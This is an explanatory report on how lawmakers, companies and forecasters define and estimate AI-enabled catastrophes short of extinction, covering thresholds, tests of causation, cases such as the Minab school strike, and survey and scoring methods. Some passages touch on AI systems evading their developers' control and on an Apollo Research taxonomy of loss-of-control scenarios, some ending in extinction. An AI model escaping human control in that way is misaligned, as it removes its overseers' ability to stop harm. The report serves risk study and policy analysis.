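# Forecasting AI-enabled catastrophes short of extinction

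## What counts as a catastrophe short of extinction

An AI-enabled catastrophe short of extinction is a disaster that artificial intelligence (AI) makes clearly more likely or more severe, and that leaves humanity alive and able to recover. It might be an epidemic that someone started with a chatbot's help, or a cyberattack by an AI agent that shuts down a country's hospitals. Lawmakers, AI companies and forecasters differ widely on how bad such an event must be to count as a catastrophe. The thresholds in common use range from about 50 deaths to the deaths of a tenth of humanity, which today means more than 800 million people.

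Public debate mostly skips catastrophes short of extinction and focuses on one number, p(doom), the probability that AI ends in disaster. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls the term "suddenly mainstream" and treats giving a p(doom) as making up a number. Harford's example is Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. Hubinger specifies the outcome, but many people who quote a p(doom) do not, so a listener cannot tell whether their 10% refers to extinction, permanent dictatorship or a very bad war.

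### From one number to a distribution

A fuller forecast assigns a probability to every level of harm, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. Forecasters call this an outcome distribution. Suppose someone gives the probabilities below for the worst AI-enabled event of the next ten years (the figures are invented).

| Worst event of the decade | Probability | Probability of this or worse |
|---|---|---|
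| No event, or fewer than 50 deaths | 60% | 100% |
| 50 to 100,000 deaths | 33% | 40% |
| 100,000 deaths to a tenth of humanity | 5.5% | 7% |
| A tenth of humanity or more, with survivors | 1% | 1.5% |
| Extinction | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The middle column is the outcome distribution. The last four figures in the right column are points on an exceedance curve, which gives the probability that harm reaches or passes each level. Adding up the middle column from the bottom gives the curve, and subtracting neighbouring points on the curve recovers the distribution. For example, the third row's probability is 7% minus 1.5%, or 5.5%. The curve cannot rise as harm grows, because every event that kills a tenth of humanity also kills at least 100,000 people. A forecaster who gives 2% to the smaller disaster and 3% to the larger has made an arithmetic error, which is easy to do when the two questions are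 on different pages of a survey.

This imaginary forecaster has a p(doom) of 0.5%, if doom means extinction. A second forecaster could have the same p(doom) but give only a 5% chance of passing 50 deaths, the first point on the curve, which is an eighth of the first forecaster's estimate. Asking for p(doom), as people usually do, would not reveal this difference.

A base rate is how often a given kind of event has happened in the past. Wars and epidemics have long records, but disasters involving AI have a very short one. A conditional forecast is the probability of an event on the assumption that something else happens. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study of language models and biological risk, respondents first estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, then estimated it again on the assumption that models had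 gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, such as a collapse from which no civilisation ever recovers. Permanence is the difficult part of this definition because nobody can observe it. Forecasters have tried to define it with numbers, such as a world population below one million for at least a million years, but nobody alive today will be able to check that forecast.

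*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a global catastrophe as deaths within five years that exceed a tenth of the population alive at the start of that period. The paper describes a 2026 survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which conducts forecasting tournaments and expert surveys. The institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also used a threshold of a tenth of humanity.

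Other writers use similar terms more loosely. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes incidents that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at a global scale", without specifying a death toll. In their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković wrote that a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage was too small to qualify, while one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses was large enough. They deliberately left the cutoff vague within that thousandfold range.

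Global and existential catastrophes overlap only in part. A plague that killed a fifth of humanity would be global but not existential if the survivors rebuilt. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might be existential even if it caused hardly any deaths, in which case it would not belong on a curve of death tolls.

In this report, an intermediate catastrophe is an event, or linked series of events, that causes at least about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage but leaves humanity alive and able to recover, and so is not existential. The lower threshold comes from American state law.

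### Thresholds in laws, company frameworks and studies

California's Senate Bill 53 became law in September 2025. It requires large developers of frontier models, the AI models that use the most computing power, to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses.

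Besides being large enough, the harm must arise from a single incident, and a frontier model must contribute to it materially in one of three ways. The model may give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it may evade the control of its developer or user. The law excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that people could find in similar form elsewhere. So a thousand separate accidents that each killed one person would not count, and neither would most of what an army does with AI.

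New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally had a different threshold. In December 2025, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still listed the act's "critical harm" as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion. Amendments in 2026 replaced that term with California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and both states now use the figure of more than 50 people. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 had also set the threshold at 100 people, with the same $1 billion, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

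Companies also set their own thresholds for catastrophe. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as an example of catastrophe. Both are far above the threshold in SB 53, which now requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they assess catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

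Recent forecasting efforts also use mixed thresholds, which either deaths or economic damage can meet. LEAP, which surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people who were highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments), asked about a "major harm event" with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of AI-generated forecasts. One of its levels is 100,000 deaths, $220 billion in damage or an equivalent amount of illness.

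The third is a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents the results from 272 experts. It classes an outcome as catastrophic if it causes more than one million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses.

| Standard | Term | People | Money | Implied rate |
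|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and RAISE Act as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million per casualty |
| RAISE Act before amendment | Critical harm | 100 dead | $1 billion | $10 million per death |
| OpenAI framework, April 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | Roughly $100 million per casualty |
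| LEAP | Major harm event | 50 dead | $100 billion | $2 billion per death |
| AIRO, one of several levels | Severity threshold | 100,000 dead | $220 billion | $2.2 million per death |
| Delphi study | Catastrophic | More than 1 million dead | $100 billion | $100,000 per death |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, upper mark | Global catastrophe | 10 million dead | $10 trillion | $1 million per death |
| LEAP and AIRO | Global catastrophe | A tenth of humanity | None | None |

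### Dollars per death

The last column shows the dollar threshold divided by the number of people. A threshold of "50 deaths or $1 billion" treats the two as equally bad for the purpose at hand, which values a death at $20 million, whether or not anyone intended it. In SB 53, the value applies to each casualty, because a serious injury counts as much as a death. When California and New York lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50, they kept the dollar figure the same, which doubled the implied value per person.

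For comparison, US agencies that weigh safety rules commonly value preventing a death at somewhat more than $10 million. The state laws' rates are reasonable by that measure, while the other rates are spread widely above and below it. LEAP's rate of $2 billion per death is 20,000 times the Delphi study's $100,000.

Suppose an AI agent runs a cyberattack that costs $5 billion and kills nobody, and, separately, an AI system's error in a rail network kills 60 people and does $50 million of damage. LEAP's question counts the train crash but not the cyberattack. MIT FutureTech's five-level Delphi scale ranks the cyberattack higher, because a $5 billion loss is "severe" (level four) and 60 deaths are only "substantial" (level three). Since the definitions differ, a gap between LEAP's probability of "major harm" and the Delphi probability of "severe harm" does not by itself show a disagreement about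 AI.

The rate also determines which part of the threshold a disaster is likely to meet first. At $2 billion per death, almost any physical disaster will reach 50 deaths long before it reaches $100 billion in damage, so LEAP's question is in practice mostly about deaths. At the Delphi study's $100,000 per death, a disaster will usually meet the damage threshold first. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people in 2005 and cost more than $100 billion. An AI-enabled disaster of that size would count as "catastrophic" in the Delphi study with about a five-hundredth of the deaths in the study's death threshold.

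That study's exchange rate between deaths and dollars also shifts within a single level. "Severe" begins at roughly 100 deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million per death, and ends at one million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death. No level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, such as a $40 billion blackout. Besides deaths and financial losses, the scheme's ten kinds of harm include harm to privacy, civil rights and democratic norms, and the organisers told the experts to go by whichever harm was worst. An expert who expected "authoritarian lock-in" and no deaths would therefore have been correct to answer "catastrophic", and the published average does not distinguish that answer from one about a pandemic.

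A mixed threshold can avoid at least one of these problems by adding the harms together. The Manifold prediction-market question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million of damage towards a total of $1 billion. That rate is as debatable as any other, but it is explicit. An incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in losses would qualify, with a total of $1.3 billion. Under SB 53's either-or rule, the same incident would meet neither threshold unless enough people were also seriously injured.

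### Persistence and official reaction

Death tolls and dollar losses measure how much harm an event does, but not how hard it is to stop. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to capture both in a taxonomy of loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer reliably direct an AI system or shut it down. They classify events by severity, which is how many people are affected and how badly, and by persistence, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. They count harm as interrupted if it stops, even if the damage already done is not reversed.

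A review of 130 works found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for their damage to be estimated in dollars. It sorts outcomes into three categories. "Deviation" causes less than $1.4 billion in damage and is easy to contain. That threshold is the $1 billion figure that a 2011 US government risk assessment used for cyberattacks on data, adjusted for inflation. "Bounded" loss of control is very harmful but can be contained at a cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and includes extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, and the other four ended in extinction. This split is surprising for a literature with a reputation for focusing on extinction, but the sample is small and the selection favoured outcomes whose damage could be estimated.

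Stix and colleagues could not estimate persistence separately, so they used the same dollar figure for both axes. Each scenario's score is 100 times the logarithm of its cost, divided by the logarithm of $550 trillion, the cost at the top of the scale. A $1.4 billion event therefore scores 62 on both severity and persistence, and all the points fall on one diagonal line. The graph cannot show a disaster that is severe but brief, or mild but impossible to stop, and these are the cases that would justify a second axis. The top of the scale also implies a rate of less than $70,000 per person, which is $550 trillion divided by the number of people alive.

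Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, defined catastrophe differently in a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. The workshop was held soon after the institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The organisers defined a "moderate catastrophe" as a disaster, or a series of disasters within 30 days, that triggers a public statement of concern from a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Senior officials included heads of state, cabinet members and national security advisers.

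A definition that requires a government to have expressed concern is useful for forecasting questions because anyone can check the news and settle them within days, while death tolls and damage estimates take years and stay in dispute. But it is a poor measure of harm, since ministers express concern about single plane crashes and may say nothing about a slow disaster in a country they seldom think about. It also rules out one of the more interesting uses of the concept, which is to study whether mid-sized disasters make governments pay attention, because it counts only the disasters that did.

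### Three past disasters and three bands

No AI system brought about COVID-19, the 2008 financial crisis or the Second World War. They are still useful tests: suppose that a disaster of the same shape happened again, and that AI had made it clearly more likely. (When such a claim of causation is justified is a separate problem.)

COVID-19 has killed about 7 million people by official counts, and about 15 million in 2020 and 2021 alone by the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths. It was large enough to pass every mixed threshold in the table, but its death toll passes Bostrom and Ćirković's upper mark only on the second estimate. Even 15 million deaths is about 0.2% of humanity, a fiftieth of the toll that the forecasting studies require for a global catastrophe. Under SB 53, the cause would matter more than the toll. An outbreak of a pathogen that someone built with a model's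 expert help would qualify, but a natural outbreak made worse by AI-written rumours probably would not.

The Second World War, the deadliest war in history, killed perhaps 70 to 85 million people, between 3% and 4% of those then alive. That too is less than a tenth of humanity, so the war was not a global catastrophe in the tournaments' sense. A small probability of "catastrophe" can therefore be less reassuring than it sounds. A war would also be hard to count under a law that requires a single incident and exempts lawful federal activity.

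The 2008 financial crisis is hard to classify. It destroyed trillions of dollars of wealth and output, but any deaths it caused came through unemployment and lost health care and are very hard to count. It is plainly catastrophic on the Delphi scale but might not qualify under the state laws. A crash in which trading systems followed their owners' instructions would involve none of the three kinds of conduct on California's list. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) has a separate section on loss of equity. According to PolicyRisk, a legislative tracking service, a fall in share value, which made up much of what people lost in 2008, is not property damage under the act.

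Both the Metaculus definition and the category of bounded loss of control include all three disasters. The definition does not distinguish between them, and the category's dollar score does so only slightly, since a loss of $1 trillion scores 81 out of 100 and a loss of $10 trillion scores 88.

Catastrophes short of extinction range from a train crash to the death of most people on Earth, so the rest of this report divides them into three bands. The lower band runs from 50 to 100,000 deaths. The middle band runs from 100,000 deaths to a tenth of humanity, and includes both COVID-19 and the Second World War. The upper band covers the loss of a tenth of humanity or more, with survivors who can recover. The boundaries come from existing forecasting questions. AIRO and the biological risk study both use 100,000 deaths as a threshold, and the tournaments use a tenth of humanity. The bands are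 very unequal in width, since deaths increase 2,000-fold from the bottom to the top of the lower band and about 8,000-fold across the middle one, but less than tenfold across the upper. The bands also measure only deaths, so a crisis like 2008, which qualifies because it exceeds the $1 billion threshold, needs a dollar figure as well.

Any published probability has to be adjusted before it goes into a band. A probability of "global catastrophe" is a point on an exceedance curve, so it includes extinction. Subtracting the probability of extinction gives the upper band, which in the invented table above is 1.5% minus 0.5%, or 1%.

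## When a disaster counts as caused by AI

Suppose a man releases a virus that kills 200,000 people, and the police find that he had asked a chatbot for help. The death toll puts the epidemic in the middle band. Whether it also counts as an AI disaster depends on which of four commonly used tests of causation one applies.

Suppose a man used a chatbot's instructions to make a virus, then released it and started an epidemic. The presence test requires only that AI played some part, so the epidemic counts. The but-for test, a term from law, requires that the event would not have happened without AI. The epidemic does not count if the man would otherwise have found the same instructions in a textbook. The probability test requires that AI raised the chance or severity of such an event by some amount. It concerns epidemics of that kind in general, so nobody has to work out what this man would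 have done without the chatbot. The proximate-cause test requires that AI was the most direct cause. The epidemic does not count, because a person released the virus, but it would if an AI agent had ordered the materials and arranged the release without anyone telling it to.

A disaster is AI-enabled if it passes the probability test by a clear margin, and AI-caused, the stricter label, if it passes the proximate-cause test.

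### The share of a risk attributable to AI

The probability test has a formula, which epidemiologists also use to estimate how much lung cancer smoking causes:

attributable share = (P with AI − P without AI) ÷ P with AI

P is the probability of the event over a fixed period. Suppose the chance that someone starts an epidemic killing 100,000 people in the next ten years is 3%, and would be 2% without AI (the figures are invented). The share is (3% − 2%) ÷ 3%, or one third. If the decade ran 10,000 times, there would be 200 such epidemics without AI and 300 with it, so AI would account for 100 of the 300, though nobody could tell which 100.

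The same calculation works for severity, with expected deaths in place of probabilities. If a blackout would have killed 40 people but kills 60 because an AI system misrouted the power, AI's share is again one third. A question about events with at least 50 deaths would count all 60, although AI added only 20.

In toxic chemical cases, some American courts accept that a substance probably caused a claimant's illness if it more than doubled the risk, which is equivalent to an attributable share above one half. By this standard, AI would not count as the cause of any particular epidemic in the example, because it raised the risk by only half.

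The formula's weak point is P without AI, which nobody can observe. "Without AI" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a world that never had AI or one where AI stays at today's level. The formula also subtracts the disasters that AI prevents from those it causes. Suppose AI tools help the police stop 50 of the 200 epidemics and help other people start 150 new ones. The total is still 300 and the share is still one third, but half of the epidemics that happen are due to AI. For natural pandemics, the share could even be negative if AI sped up vaccines enough.

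The test used to decide whether AI caused a disaster can change a forecast more than disagreement about the facts. The forecasters in the table all agree that the chance of such an epidemic is 3%, that nine in ten of the people who start one would use a chatbot, that AI prevents none, and that an AI agent acting alone would start one in thirty of these epidemics.

| Test | Epidemics that count | Forecast |
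|---|---|---|
| Presence | Nine in ten | 2.7% |
| But-for | The extra third | 1% |
| Probability, raised by at least half | All | 3% |
| Proximate cause | One in thirty | 0.1% |

When forecasters apply the probability test to a whole class of events, either every event in the class counts or none does. If the test required the risk to double, the 3% would fall to zero.

### How question writers draw the line

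The Forecasting Research Institute describes the 50-death question in its LEAP survey as covering an "AI-driven" event, and the question about the death of a tenth of humanity as covering a catastrophe "directly caused by AI". "Driven" seems looser than "directly caused", so the two probabilities may not belong on the same exceedance curve. For its AIRO dashboard, the institute used the words "AI was the proximate cause" for the death of a tenth of humanity, but at lower levels of harm it includes human-caused epidemics among the "AI-related incidents" it tracks. An epidemic that a terrorist started with a chatbot's help could therefore count if it killed 100,000 people but not if it killed 800 million.

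That is a large gap, because helping people build weapons is one of the main ways AI might kill on that scale. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorted six kinds of risk by several features, including whether the source is a human, an AI or both. Chin classed humans as the source of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, so a strict reading of "proximate cause" excludes all of them. Chin also described harms from interactions among many AI agents that can't be traced to any one agent, and indirect harms, such as political breakdown after mass unemployment. A proximate-cause test fits these poorly too, because it assumes a short series of causes with an identifiable last step.

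Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, wrote a forecasting question that ties causation to blame. Manifold's copy, *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI systems*, requires the AI to be the "primary cause" of the harm, and forecasters can think of this as who is legally or morally at fault. If an AI system designs a bridge and no human reviews the design, a collapse counts. It does not count if a human engineer who knows that the system makes mistakes reviews and approves the design, because the engineer is then at fault.

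This rule is clearer than most, and it matches how professions assign liability. Its drawback is that the same bridge collapse could be classified differently depending on whether an engineer signed off on the design. An engineer who approves 200 AI designs a day has not usefully reviewed any of them, but the paperwork would look the same as if they had. As AI systems get better and people check them less carefully, more of the resulting disasters could count as human-caused under this rule.

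Another Manifold question, on incidents costing $1 billion, requires both that the harm be a direct consequence of the AI's decisions, actions or output and that it would not have happened without AI. According to Manifold's summary, the question's creator later clarified that an event qualifies if a human tells an AI to cause a disaster but leaves the detailed planning and control to the AI. So if a criminal told an agent to shut down a city's hospitals and the agent worked out how, the incident would count. Under Carlini's rule it probably would not, because the criminal would be to blame.

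Some questions don't define their terms. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's draft question *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025) has only a link to a news story as its description. Two people who expect the same events could give it 1% and 50% because they interpret the question differently.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports that Iranian officials counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. A United Nations fact-finding mission put the toll at 157, including 123 children, and Iranian state media put it at 182. All three counts are more than three times the 50-death threshold.

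The school was next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, and US military records still listed the school site as a Corps facility. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* described satellite images showing that walls and a separate entrance had been added. But a reviewer without older images for comparison would have had little reason to doubt the records.

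The US military used AI through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence from many sources and helping staff plan strikes. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation whose sources had taken part in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that Maven recommended the school site as a target for the first day, and that some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. The system had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm, whose office had lost staff, did not assess the site.

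The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three sources who told CNN that the military, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated calls to recheck old intelligence, even though its target-development software carried alerts.

The official findings since then are incomplete. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but by March a preliminary US military inquiry had concluded that the United States carried out the strike, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). The New York Times (2026) reported that month that investigators were examining whether AI models were at fault. The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official later told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that the failures went back years and involved several layers.

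In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission held that the United States had acted with "recklessness" and cited civil society groups that considered failures of target verification the most likely explanation. A State Department official told CNN that the administration did not find the mission's report credible. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had still not released its own findings. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), from the same day, former officials said that the AI systems had largely done what their programmers intended and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September article *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

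By Bloomberg's account, the strike passes the presence test, and the AI Incident Database's *Palantir* page lists it as an AI incident. But outsiders sometimes can't apply even this test. When Airwars and The Independent investigated a different deadly strike, a spokesperson told them that the US military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

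US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have managed before Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute. If a fixed fraction of strikes are mistakes, there were also ten times as many mistakes. For the probability test, the share of the first day's mistakes attributable to Maven would then be (10 − 1) ÷ 10, or 90%, even if Maven was no more error-prone than human analysts. The share would be smaller over the whole war, because a slower campaign might have reached many of the same targets in later weeks.

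The result of the but-for test depends on where the school site ranked on the target list. A force limited to 100 targets might have left the site out, or it might have kept it because Iran's navy was a priority for Trump. A strike a week later might have hit an empty building, if the school had closed because of the war. Only people inside the Pentagon might be able to determine what would have happened.

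The proximate-cause test gives a firmer answer, which is that Minab was probably AI-enabled but not AI-caused. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack, and the retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision. The error was in a record that people had failed to update.

Under Carlini's rule the strike would add nothing to the total, since a human presumably approved it. The toll is high enough for Manifold's $1 billion question, so whether the strike counted would depend on the but-for test. LEAP's wording is harder to apply. Respondents named autonomous or AI-assisted military systems among the more likely sources of an "AI-driven" event, which suggests that some would count a strike like this one. But they answered in May and June, three months after Minab, and the median expert still did not treat the question as settled.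 Either the question covered only later events or most of them thought Minab did not qualify.

### Facebook in Myanmar and the Boeing 737 MAX

In August 2017, after attacks by Rohingya militants, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières estimated that violence killed at least 6,700 people in the first month. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. For years before the campaign, most people in Myanmar had used the internet mainly through Facebook, where posts calling for violence against the Rohingya had spread widely. Facebook ranked posts with machine-learning systems that predicted which ones users would react to. In *The Social Atrocity* (2022), Amnesty International concluded that these systems had actively amplified the hatred and so contributed substantially to the violence.

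A ranking algorithm is AI by most definitions, so the killings pass the presence test. They almost certainly fail the proximate-cause test, since soldiers did most of the killing under orders. The but-for test is also hard to pass for the campaign as a whole, because the army had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before Facebook existed, and it ran its own propaganda accounts. Amnesty's argument is stronger on the probability test, but nobody has credibly estimated how much the ranking added. Even a small share would matter, because 1% of 6,700 deaths is 67, which is more than 50.

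The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes present the opposite problem. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing all 157. In both, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. An automated system called MCAS, which relied on that sensor alone, repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

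MCAS acted directly, with no human approving each movement, and the crashes would very probably not have happened without it. But most current definitions of AI would exclude it, because it followed fixed rules and learned nothing from data. A learned system with the same flaw would have passed all four tests, although under Carlini's rule the engineers who approved it might still be at fault.

| Event | Deaths | AI present | But-for | More likely or more severe | Proximate cause |
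|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minab strike | At least 156 | Yes, by press accounts | Disputed | Probably | No |
| Violence against the Rohingya | At least 6,700 | Yes | Unlikely for the whole campaign | Probably, by an unknown amount | No |
| 737 MAX crashes | 189 and 157 | Only if fixed rules count | Yes, if MCAS is AI | Yes, if MCAS is AI | Arguably, if MCAS is AI |

If a 50-death question had been open at the time, a presence test would have resolved it as yes in 2017, and a probability test probably would have too. Under a strict proximate-cause test, the question would still be open after Minab, unless MCAS counts as AI. The base rate for the lower band is therefore several events in a decade or none, depending on the test. A forecaster using a loose test should put the chance of another such event by 2050 close to 100%. LEAP's experts gave 62%, so many of them must have had a stricter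 test in mind.

### Is AI entangled with every catastrophe?

LEAP's respondents also disagreed about how much of the risk of a global catastrophe comes from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute divided each respondent's probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI this century by their probability of one from any cause. For the median expert, AI's share was 67% if AI progresses rapidly by 2030 and about 30% if it progresses slowly. Respondents who gave AI a higher share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Those who gave it a lower share argued that the main risks without AI are substantial on their own.

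Part of this dispute is about words. Once every army, hospital and laboratory uses AI, every catastrophe will pass the presence test, just as every modern war involves electricity, though nobody asks what share of wars electricity causes. The claim that AI is entangled with other catastrophes is substantive only if it means that AI makes them more likely or more deadly, and that has to be argued separately for each route. It is plausible for engineered epidemics and for some wars between nuclear powers, but much less plausible for a virus that jumps from bats to people, where AI might well reduce the toll.

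The median forecasts suggest that most experts sided with the second camp, perhaps without meaning to. With rapid progress, they put the risk by 2100 at 10% from AI and 15% from any cause, which leaves 5% for everything else. With slow progress, they put the risk from AI at 2%, and AI's 30% share of the total risk implies a total of about 7%, which also leaves about 5%. The subtraction is rough because the median of the ratios need not equal the ratio of the medians. The remainder barely changes between the two scenarios. With rapid progress, it should be smaller if other risks came to count as AI risks as AI spread, and larger if AI made those risks worse without directly causing the disaster.

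In AIRO's forecasts, AI's share of catastrophe risk rises with the time horizon. Dividing the institute's figures for AI-caused catastrophe by those for any catastrophe gives 25% over the next twelve months, 43% by 2030 and 71% by 2050. These shares are high for a question that requires AI to be the proximate cause. The language models behind the forecasts may be predicting that AI systems will directly kill people on an enormous scale, or they may be applying "proximate" loosely.

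None of these ratios is the attributable share, because none subtracts the catastrophes that would have happened without AI. If slow progress stands in for "without AI", LEAP's scenarios give a rough estimate of (15% − 7%) ÷ 15%, or a little over half. Both totals cover deaths from any cause, so nobody would have to decide whether AI caused a particular war or plague.

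## How forecasters ask about a range of outcomes

The same beliefs can produce different numbers depending on how a survey asks the question. For example, a survey might ask Mara, the imaginary forecaster from the opening section, how many people the deadliest AI-enabled event of the next ten years will kill. As before, Mara gives 60% to no event or fewer than 50 deaths, 33% to the lower band, 5.5% to the middle band, 1% to the upper band and 0.5% to extinction.

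### Four ways to ask

A survey can use a series of yes-or-no questions about whether an event will kill at least 50 people, at least 100,000, at least a tenth of humanity, or everyone. Mara gives probabilities of 40%, 7%, 1.5% and 0.5%, which are four points on her exceedance curve. Each question has a clear answer that anyone can check later, unless humanity is extinct. But her answers don't show how the probability is spread between those thresholds. Her 33% for 50 to 100,000 deaths could come mostly from train crashes or mostly from epidemics that kill tens of thousands, and an analyst would have to fit a curve to guess which.

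The survey can instead give Mara 100 points to divide among the five categories. Her answers then add up to 100%, and she has to weigh the categories against each other. If she can only use whole points, she cannot give extinction 0.5% and must round to 0% or 1%. Giving her 1,000 points would solve that problem, but the format would still lose all detail within each category, and the choice of categories can change the answers.

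A quantile question gives a probability and asks for the death toll that has that chance of being exceeded. If asked for the toll with a 25% chance of being exceeded, Mara might say 600. Her answers for 50% and 75% would both be below 50, because she thinks a serious event is less likely than not. A survey that asked only for these three quantiles would miss almost everything she believes about large disasters. To capture those beliefs, it would have to ask for the toll with a 1% chance of being exceeded, which for Mara is more than a tenth of humanity. Quantile questions have the advantage that they don't suggest a death toll to her, but they are useful in the tail only if she can tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance.

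Conditional forecasts record some of the reasoning behind a number. Suppose Mara gives rapid AI progress a 30% chance, and puts the chance of at least 100,000 deaths at 14% with rapid progress and 4% without it. Her overall probability is then 0.3 × 14% + 0.7 × 4% = 7%, which matches her answer on the ladder. A reader who thinks rapid progress is more likely can replace the 30% with a higher figure and recalculate. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends conditional questions because officials cannot learn from a bare probability whether a policy would change it. However, Mara has to answer more questions, and nobody can score her forecast for the scenario that does not happen.

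The difference between two conditional forecasts can reflect the circumstances in which a policy is adopted as well as the policy's effect. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Reciprocal Scoring* with mask mandates during COVID-19. A forecaster who is convinced that mandates save lives may still predict more deaths if the government issues one, because governments are more likely to do so when many people are dying. Similarly, Mara might put the chance of 100,000 deaths at 9% if governments pass a strict AI law and 6% if they don't, only because she expects such laws to follow frightening incidents. To estimate the law's effect, researchers can ask her to suppose that it takes effect immediately, with everything else unchanged, and compare that answer with her ordinary forecast.

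Forecasters can build a risk model from a long chain of conditional forecasts. Mara could estimate the chance that someone tries to start an epidemic with AI's help, the chance that the attempt succeeds, and the chance that the resulting epidemic kills 100,000 people, then multiply the three. Jackson, Raman and colleagues trace this approach in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors, which broke a catastrophic failure into smaller events and combined their probabilities. They caution that the method assumes engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which is realistic for a reactor but not for an AI system that people use for almost anything. The individual probabilities also have to come from experts, who often find it hard to calibrate them well. Probabilities are well calibrated when, for example, events called 10% likely happen about 10% of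 the time.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule compares a forecast with what happened. The most common is the Brier score:

Brier score = (f − x)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Mara's 40% forecast for an event with at least 50 deaths would score 0.36 if such an event happens and 0.16 if it does not.

If Mara believes the probability is p but reports f, her expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). Her report affects only the first term, which is smallest when f equals p, so her best strategy is to report what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

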